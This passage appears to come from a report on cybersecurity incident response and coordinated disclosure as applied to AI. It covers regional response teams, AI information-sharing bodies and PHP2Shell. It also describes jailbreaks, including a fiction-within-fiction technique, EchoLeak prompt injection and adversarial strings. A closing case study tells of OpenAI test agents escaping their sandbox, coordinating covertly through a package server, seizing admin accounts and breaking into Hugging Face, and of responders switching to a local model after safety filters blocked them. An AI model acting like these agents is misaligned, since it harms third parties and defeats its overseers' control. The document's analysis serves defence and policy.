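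Around the same time, European teams were finding that even a regional centre was hard to run. In 1997 the association of European research networks had started a pilot project called EuroCERT, run by the British research network, to keep contact details, pass reports across borders and build an overall picture. Some teams wanted it only to forward messages, while others expected it to work on incidents. Several thought it too "top-down" and saw it as competing with their own work. In September 1999, with the money about to run out, its principal operator took a job at Cisco, the network equipment maker, and EuroCERT closed. About a week later, representatives of several teams met in Amsterdam and decided against a permanent centre because their needs differed too much.

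They still wanted a way to tell which new teams were genuine. Kossakowski and Stikvoort designed one, the Trusted Introducer, and their two companies launched it in September 2000. Any legitimate team could appear on its list. A team could also pay to apply for accreditation, for which the service checked whether the team followed good practice. By the end of 2001 the service had listed 55 teams and accredited eight, and by 2006 it had listed 92 and accredited 48. The two companies were still running it in 2020.

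EuroCERT had acted as an intermediary between teams, whereas the Trusted Introducer checked their credentials and let them deal with each other directly, which is probably one reason the Trusted Introducer lasted. Stikvoort called accreditation "a boundary condition for trust" and did not claim that it makes people trust each other. European trainers learned the same thing when they started a two-day course for new responders. The participants asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday evening.

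The Asia-Pacific teams set up their own forum, APCERT, in 2003, with fifteen teams from twelve economies. It did more day-to-day incident work than its European counterpart because its members needed help translating each other's reports. Its accreditation scheme suited a region with large differences in wealth, since new teams paid nothing. A team became a general member if nobody on the steering committee objected within seven days.

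Andrew Cormack, who ran the British academic team, suggested in 2003 that "maybe the concept of trust would not scale" beyond regional groups. Trust stayed regional for several reasons. People came to trust those they met repeatedly, and they went to nearby meetings. Bodies such as the European Commission paid for the training their own regions needed. Regions were also separated by language and time zone.

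Slayton and Clarke attribute this outcome to the way the system grew, through friendships and regional funding, and do not think it was inevitable. They point out that encryption and security advisories did become worldwide. The experience of Japan's teams also supports their view. Van Wyk remembered at least half a dozen Japanese responders at every technical meeting, including those in Santiago and Lima. Colleagues on different continents can get to know each other too if somebody pays for the travel, although few teams could afford to travel as the Japanese did.

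### When governments fall out

FIRST later suspended some members for reasons unrelated to how well they handled incidents. In September 2019 it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, because new US export rules had made sharing technical information with the company legally risky. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams. Responders elsewhere could still telephone people they knew in those countries, but FIRST no longer gave them an accepted channel for that contact.

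Response teams can work together even when their countries are hostile to each other. In the early 2000s, nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks, for instance after the Japanese prime minister visited a war shrine. Response teams and Internet providers from all three countries still held a joint incident drill in 2004, a year before their governments officially agreed that the teams should cooperate. Export law was harder to work around in the Huawei case, because American members would have faced penalties at home for ignoring it.

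### Sharing among AI developers

The most developed AI arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023. All six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, lists three categories that the agreement covers. The first is flaws in AI models, such as "jailbreaks", ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. The second is threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

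The Frontier Model Forum took twenty months from its founding to reach this agreement, and spent about a year of that working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but did not say how many warnings they had exchanged or how fast. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a contribution to an online discussion, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the members enforce it.

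It is also unclear how well the categories fit an AI control incident. A developer whose agent has broken into another company's servers has something urgent to report, but it is neither a jailbreak nor an attack on the developer's model. "Model autonomy" comes closest, although the forum lists it as a capability to study, not an event to report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's slides for a government workshop, separates the continuous exchange of knowledge from the containment of an incident in real time, and places the forum's own channel under the former. The channel is therefore closer to FIRST's closed technical meetings than to the Pittsburgh desk that took calls at night.

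President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). American banks, hospitals and other industries already have ISACs, through which companies warn one another of attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

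In July the White House also announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. CISA has more practice than any other agency at taking incident reports from companies, and in January 2025 it published procedures for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. A new group that leaves it out has to build its own contacts with the companies that might report incidents.

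The Open Secure AI Alliance has the most detailed plan for sharing information about incidents. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 August the alliance published draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

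Under the draft, a company would report an incident to the exchange in confidence. The exchange would analyse it, notify anyone else affected, look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice. Members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They would also have to preserve evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists what this could include: the instructions given to the model, the tools it used, the model and safeguard versions, the credentials involved and a full timeline. If several companies kept these records in the same format, their analysts would be less likely to repeat the mistake over WANK. The history of IODEF suggests starting with a shorter list that everyone fills in the same way.

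SAFE would also collect near-misses, events that did not become incidents but foreseeably could have. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. "An agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published," he said, but other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt.

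The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model, but the comparison leaves out an important incentive. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A voluntary alliance has no penalties to waive, and the draft doesn't change its members' existing legal duties. An AI company would therefore report its own failures mainly in the hope that others would do the same.

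In early September, when SAFE was still a proposal, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by competing companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, so its plan for reporting agents' actions did not include the companies with some of the most capable agents.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text sets no deadlines. To act on the promise, the signatories still have to decide who sends an alert, to which address, and how soon.

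### Rival companies, competition law and borders

The people who stopped the 1988 worm worked mostly for universities and laboratories that had little to lose by helping one another. The leading AI developers are a handful of companies that compete for the same customers and staff, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. A warning about a stolen password is very different from price fixing, but a conversation about a dangerous model can easily turn to when each company plans to release its next one. A careful lawyer may therefore want to read messages before they go out, and a day's delay for that review would be serious during an attack.

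In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The existing legal protections for companies that share information are uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyberattack. According to the think tank FDD (2026), Congress let the law lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only until 30 January 2026; the House then proposed another short extension, to the end of September. In November the law was again close to expiring while a government task force discussed how to get banks and energy companies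 to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced the council where companies and officials discussed incidents. The new council lacks the liability protections that industry had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

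Even a company with no legal worries may not want to reveal how it trains and tests its models. A full account of an AI control incident could show rivals what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards are weak. This is less of an obstacle in the first hours, when a victim mostly needs indicators, the traces of an attack that others can look for in their own systems, such as a host name or a stolen credential. Indicators reveal little about a model. The trade secrets are in the later analysis of why the agent acted as it did, which is also what other developers would learn most from.

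FIRST had similar worries when companies began to join. By 1996 they made up 39 per cent of its members, the largest group, and a task force feared that competition and confidentiality agreements with paying customers would keep them from cooperating. Slayton and Clarke find that the concern faded, partly because many responders moved from universities to companies and kept their old contacts. AI researchers also change employers often, so the precedent is encouraging, but it is not a close match. Those companies mostly handled attacks on their customers or flaws in one product among many, whereas an AI developer would be telling its rivals about failures in the product its business depends on.

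Trust between the United States and China may be the hardest to build. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, and no similar channel connects American and Chinese AI developers. Meserole devoted part of the June testimony to foreign rivals that copy American models by training on their outputs, which suggests there is little trust to build on. Export controls would complicate any exchange, as they did with Huawei. Yet an agent that escaped from a developer in one country could attack computers in the other within minutes. The best available route is probably FIRST, the older network, which China's national CERT joined in 2002. The CERT's staff can act on a report of a break-in without discussing the AI model behind it.

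One reply is that a small group is much easier to organise. Six companies make 15 pairs, so staff at each could know their counterparts at the other five personally. The 59 members of FIRST in 1996 made 1,711 pairs, too many for everyone to know one another that way. Meserole also argues that building on trusted relationships will be faster than setting up new institutions, and the fate of EuroCERT supports that. The six companies could exchange names and night-time telephone numbers this week, and test the numbers every few months, without settling any of the harder legal questions.

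Near-misses are harder to report anonymously in a small group. If one of six companies reports that its agent tried to get out of a test environment, the other five can probably guess which one, and a company that expects this may not report at all. A larger exchange such as SAFE would make the reporting company harder to identify.

A list of six would also leave out most of the people who need a warning. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI had not joined the alliance for which Hugging Face helped draft SAFE. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups and could introduce their members to each other, much as Fraser did for the German team. The next victim may be a hospital or a small software company that belongs to neither, so an AI developer also needs contact details for the national CERTs.

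## Coordinated disclosure, from a reported flaw to a public fix

Response teams also pass on warnings about vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. Several people told Berkeley about sendmail's debugging mode years before the 1988 worm exploited it, but no procedure ensured that a warning led to a fix in every copy of the program. Coordinated disclosure provides one. The finder of a flaw tells the product's maker privately, and the public learns of it once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The finder hopes that the maker can finish the fix before an attacker discovers the same flaw.

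### From a private report to an advisory

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure as CERT/CC practises it. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the company's internal work between those two steps. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts its list of stages from ISO/IEC 30111.

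Suppose a researcher discovers that an attacker can use a specially prepared picture to take over any program that uses a certain free image library. The project's security policy should give an address for confidential reports, and the researcher writes there. If nobody answers, the researcher can ask CERT/CC or a national CERT to act as coordinator and find the right person.

The maintainers then try to reproduce the problem. The security team for PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, wants the shortest script that triggers the flaw, the exact version and operating system, and an explanation of what an attacker controls and gains. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), reporters most often skimp on the explanation, although it determines how serious the flaw is.

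The next step is to find everyone affected. Other companies may have copied the library into cameras, phones and hospital equipment, and the maintainers may not know who they are. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes these unknown "downstream" makers among the problems it covers, along with makers whose disclosure policies conflict, as when one company insists on publishing while another still needs a month. Since 2020 CERT/CC has run such cases on a shared website, VINCE, where the finder and all the makers can talk to one another.

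Those who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. The maintainers write the fix in private, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong. They may also give the patch early to organisations that repackage the software for large numbers of users. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that projects draw up a list of these organisations, known as an embargo list, before any report arrives. Adding an organisation to the list lets more users get the patch on the first day, but it also increases the risk of a leak.

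All the makers publish on the agreed date, because a company that released its patch a week early would show attackers where to look in the others' products. Each advisory gives the flaw's number from the CVE list, so readers can tell that different advisories concern the same problem. Users then have to install the patch, and many are slow to do so.

Real cases are less orderly. CERT/CC notes that stages can happen out of order or more than once, since each company that receives a report may want to validate it independently. A second researcher may report a flaw that is already under embargo. The maker then knows that the flaw is easier to find than it had hoped, and has to decide whether to tell the newcomer about the embargo and publish sooner.

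### Where the deadlines came from

In its early years, CERT/CC generally held back an advisory until manufacturers had a fix, and it set them no deadline. People who reported flaws complained that they heard nothing more, and system managers complained that attackers were already using flaws that the centre would not discuss. Secrecy also gave manufacturers less reason to hurry, and some had already been slow to fix the well-known flaws that the worm exploited.

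In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could publish a flaw in full, often with a program that exploited it. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that system managers could protect themselves only against flaws they knew about, and that manufacturers fixed flaws faster once customers were angry. Opponents replied that a working exploit helps many attackers who could not have written one. Both arguments were sound, and they supported a compromise in which the manufacturer gets some time to fix a flaw before it is published, but cannot delay publication indefinitely.

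CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established standard.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, set a 90-day deadline for fixes when it started in 2014. The following January it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly that its customers would suffer. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for a maker with a patch on the way. Since 2021 it has also usually withheld the technical details for 30 days after a patch that arrives on time, so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days for flaws already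 under attack. The international standards set no number of days, so each finder can choose its own deadline.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tested part of the question of whether deadlines work. The researchers combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to track how long each software maker took to patch each flaw. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a maker who had not yet released a patch would do so at a given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure raised that chance almost two and a half times.

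If a company had a 2 per cent chance of releasing its patch on any given day, disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 5 per cent and cut the average remaining wait from 50 days to little more than 20. Arora and his colleagues also found that makers of open-source software patched faster than makers of closed software, and that makers responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that had not been disclosed through CERT/CC.

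Nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random, so part of the effect may come from differences between the flaws. The data are also from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common. Still, the effect is large and in the expected direction. It supports having a deadline, but it can't settle whether 45 days is better than 90. That depends both on how much sooner patches arrive and on how many attacks come from people who learned of the flaw from the disclosure.

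### The CVE list

In the 1990s every maker of security software had its own name for the same flaw. A manager with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether they had found the same flaw or two different ones. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list to give each publicly known flaw one number.

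Much of the work of responding to a software flaw depends on its CVE number, which distinguishes it from similar flaws. A hospital can use the number to search its inventory for affected machines, a scanner can check for the same flaw, and a national CERT can warn that attackers are using it. MITRE no longer assigns most CVE numbers itself. It and its partners have authorised hundreds of companies and projects to number flaws in their own products, and PHP has numbered its own since 2019.

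The US government pays for the CVE list through CISA. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment, and the service did not stop. By then several board members had announced a CVE Foundation to end the list's dependence on a single government. Luxembourg's response centre presented a decentralised numbering system the same month, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May.

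The CVE programme continued after the extension ended and was still numbering flaws in the autumn of 2026. The alternatives offer some protection against another lapse, provided they keep cross-referencing CVE numbers. If they stopped, responders would again have to translate between different names for the same flaw.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI tools have made vulnerability reports easy to write. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, were not vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced, about seven for every CVE. Daubois, a member of the team, writes that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. The team uses an OpenAI model to check claims and group reports with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. PHP is only one project, but others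 are clearly under pressure too. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers to many open-source projects, now takes weeks to review some of their reports.

PHP's emergency in October, which became known as PHP2Shell, suggests that maintainers may no longer have a few months to fix serious flaws privately. If they did, the increase in reports would be manageable.

A developer noticed the flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside audit. PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. In theory an attacker might exploit this, but nobody knew how. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking existing software, opening new ways to crash a server, or forcing many add-on developers to change their code. The team needed consensus to decide and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation's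 *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) acknowledges that this was "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported that the same flaw could be used to run commands on a web server without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent further methods of attack on 24 August. Calif and OpenAI were working within one programme, so it is less surprising that their reports came on the same day. Even so, three groups had reported ways to exploit the weakness or its cause within two weeks, after it had seemed theoretical for two years. Maintainers can no longer safely leave a flaw unfixed just because nobody has yet found a way to use it.

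According to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), the developers opened the proposed fix on 25 September and completed it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. Under CERT/CC's rule of 2000, the flaw would normally have become public on 25 September, 45 days after Calif's report and more than three weeks before the fix was ready. Google's 90-day deadline would have left enough time.

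The release was planned for Thursday 22 October, but on Tuesday afternoon the CVE numbers for the flaw and a second, related one began to circulate online. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News was removed, but screenshots had already spread. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, adding that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". PHP announced that it would release the patches on Wednesday instead. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the notice, in which the PHP team told users to prepare and reserved the right to publish even earlier, but did not disclose which versions were at risk.

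Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation argued it could not have released the patches at once because it was still packaging them. Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, gave its customers the repaired software early on Wednesday, before the official release. Attackers could then study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up.

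Someone may have been exploiting the flaw before any of this, since Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That makes Lorenc's worry more reasonable, but it is a better argument for an earlier release to everyone than for protecting one company's customers first.

Unofficial advice filled the gap until Wednesday, as it had in 1988. The most common tip was to switch off a PHP setting. Daubois points out that this helped only against the second flaw, and that none of the write-ups he read mentioned the stopgap that the official advisory lists first. The rumours were right about the danger, but most of their advice was wrong. An early official notice with one reliable stopgap might have helped, although attackers can also learn from a stopgap where to look.

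Large-scale attacks began shortly after the patches came out, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new version. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By 30 October, the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. The harm was limited, but intruders compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government, Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

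It is hard to say how much of this the embargo achieved. It held for ten weeks, long enough for a difficult repair, and the companies that repackage PHP had the patch by the time the flaw became public. Without the embargo, most sites would have faced a known flaw with no fix. But PHP issued patches only for version 8.2 and later, and Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get one. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the project had to repair seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

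### A flaw that no company can patch

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the Internet. Unlike PHP, this mathematics has no owner.

Earlier that year Anthropic had published similar findings openly in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so there was nobody to warn before publication. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours. The AES result was subtler and harder to validate. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts may still have to confirm that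 it proves the right theorem.

The later findings did concern encryption in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies' researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the dates of discovery, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

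The remedy is to replace the encryption. The companies urged everyone to move to "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and were designed by the US standards institute to withstand future quantum computers. The switch means changing every browser, server, bank card and factory controller that relies on the old encryption, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A presidential order in June had given federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

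An embargo normally ends when a fix exists. Here the replacement already existed, but the danger will last until most of the world has adopted it. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now to read later. Publishing the method could therefore expose old secrets even after the replacement is adopted. CERT/CC's exception from 2000 for changes to an established standard allowed for delaying publication in such a case, but it gave no guidance on how long to wait.

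Partial disclosure also caused confusion. The US government issued its first warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, and said only that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems". Anthropic had just published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, after showing it to a panel of outside cryptographers and the government. Readers could not tell whether the warning referred to that research. If it had, the advice to move to those standards would have looked doubtful. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said the next day that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and still trusted its standards. The companies confirmed on 5 December that the two matters were unrelated.

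*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by then, a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. One joint notice on the first day, plainly stating which standards remained sound, would have prevented much of the confusion without helping attackers.

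Publishing together was possible in principle, since agencies from the United States, Britain and Australia and eight technology companies jointly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. For everyone else, preparation mostly means building systems so that one algorithm can replace another without a redesign, which specialists call agility. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats that ability as the real measure of readiness.

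### Flaws in AI models themselves

The disclosure procedure is hardest to apply to flaws in AI models, partly because it is difficult to decide which flaws count as vulnerabilities. The CERT guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Helping a stranger make a poison violates a policy, though perhaps not a security policy, and giving a wrong answer about history probably doesn't violate any policy.

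Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary software flaws. In September 2023 the security company Trail of Bits told CERT/CC about LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, including a chatbot's answers. CERT/CC brought in the main chip makers, several of which prepared fixes, and Trail of Bits published its findings in January 2024. Other flaws involve both the software and the model. In 2025 Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The flaw received a CVE number, and Microsoft could fix it on its own servers.

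A jailbreak differs from a software flaw because no particular line of code is wrong. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training. The developer can filter the reported requests or answers, or train the model further on examples of refusing such requests. Either fix may stop the reported wording but miss a variation, and further training can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, such as by making it refuse harmless questions. A software patch can have side effects too, but an engineer can usually find the error and test that it is gone, whereas a model's developer can usually show only that an attack succeeds less often.

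In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it break off and output passages from its training data, some of them containing personal details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, as is customary in software. They noted that OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word, but that this would not fix the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data.

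A jailbreak can also work on more than one developer's models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search for strings of characters that would make small, openly available models obey harmful requests. The researchers then tried the strings on commercial models they had no access to during the search. At their most effective, the strings worked on 87 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 47 per cent to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent to Claude 2. These differences show that safeguards matter. The strings probably transfer because the models have similar training methods and data, so a finder who warns only one developer may leave several others exposed. If anyone can download a model, its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the existing copies.

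CERT/CC has tried to handle a jailbreak as it would a flaw that affects several vendors. In April 2025 it published a note on two techniques that worked on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In one technique, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it where no rules applied. The note gave readers a common reference and the companies one place to respond. CERT/CC could not announce a common patch because each company had to adjust its own safeguards.

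In 2024 Householder and others at Carnegie Mellon, where an AI security team now works alongside CERT/CC, described their experience in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that AI systems are still software and that the field should build on the existing disclosure procedure instead of inventing a separate one. This argument holds up well for LeftoverLocals and EchoLeak, but less well for jailbreaks, where the finder and the developer may disagree about whether there is a flaw and whether it has been fixed.

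Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would file reports in a standard form, with enough detail for others to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports about safety as well as security, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who kept to agreed rules. That promise matters because testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service, and a researcher who loses an account can't continue the work. A shared centre would then pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

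AI developers have adopted parts of coordinated disclosure. Anthropic has paid outside researchers since 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request, and in July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one to vetted participants who agreed to confidentiality. In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a programme for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, such as hidden text on a web page that takes control of an agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify, a condition that would make little sense for most software flaws. Google, by contrast, excluded jailbreaks from its October 2025 rewards programme for AI flaws and asked people to report them through the product itself, saying that they need long-term work across many teams. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other organisations, published standard legal wording to protect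 researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

The shared centre has made the least progress. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its six members share jailbreaks with one another, but outsiders cannot file reports through it, and developers outside the group, including DeepSeek, do not receive the jailbreaks that members share. A researcher whose jailbreak works on eight companies' models can report it to each company under that company's rules, or ask CERT/CC to take the case.

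## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a test of AI incident response

In July 2026 OpenAI had to respond to an incident that its own AI agents had caused. It was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Some of their usual safeguards were switched off, and they were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they copied private code and data. Nobody had told them to, so this was an AI control incident. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not learn they were its own until 20 July.

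### Three alerts at OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own there. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet through the server, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

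The first alert came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before, but responders did not discover this for another week.

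Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. Staff restoring it on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog, the same day.

OpenAI could use coordinated disclosure to handle the flaw, but it had no comparable routine for responding to what the agents had done. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's timeline shows no further alert for eleven days, a period that includes the entire break-in at Hugging Face.

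The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual requests. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Early the next day, responders shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

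### Hugging Face's side

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the intrusion came to light when several weak signals turned out to be connected. Each of the early probes had been too minor to escalate, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday 13 July. It then closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

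Hugging Face's responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first gave the logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours work that they would normally have expected to take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

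Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a detailed post-mortem on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* puts the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on an outside computing service. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions took place on Saturday 11 July, more than on the following two days combined.

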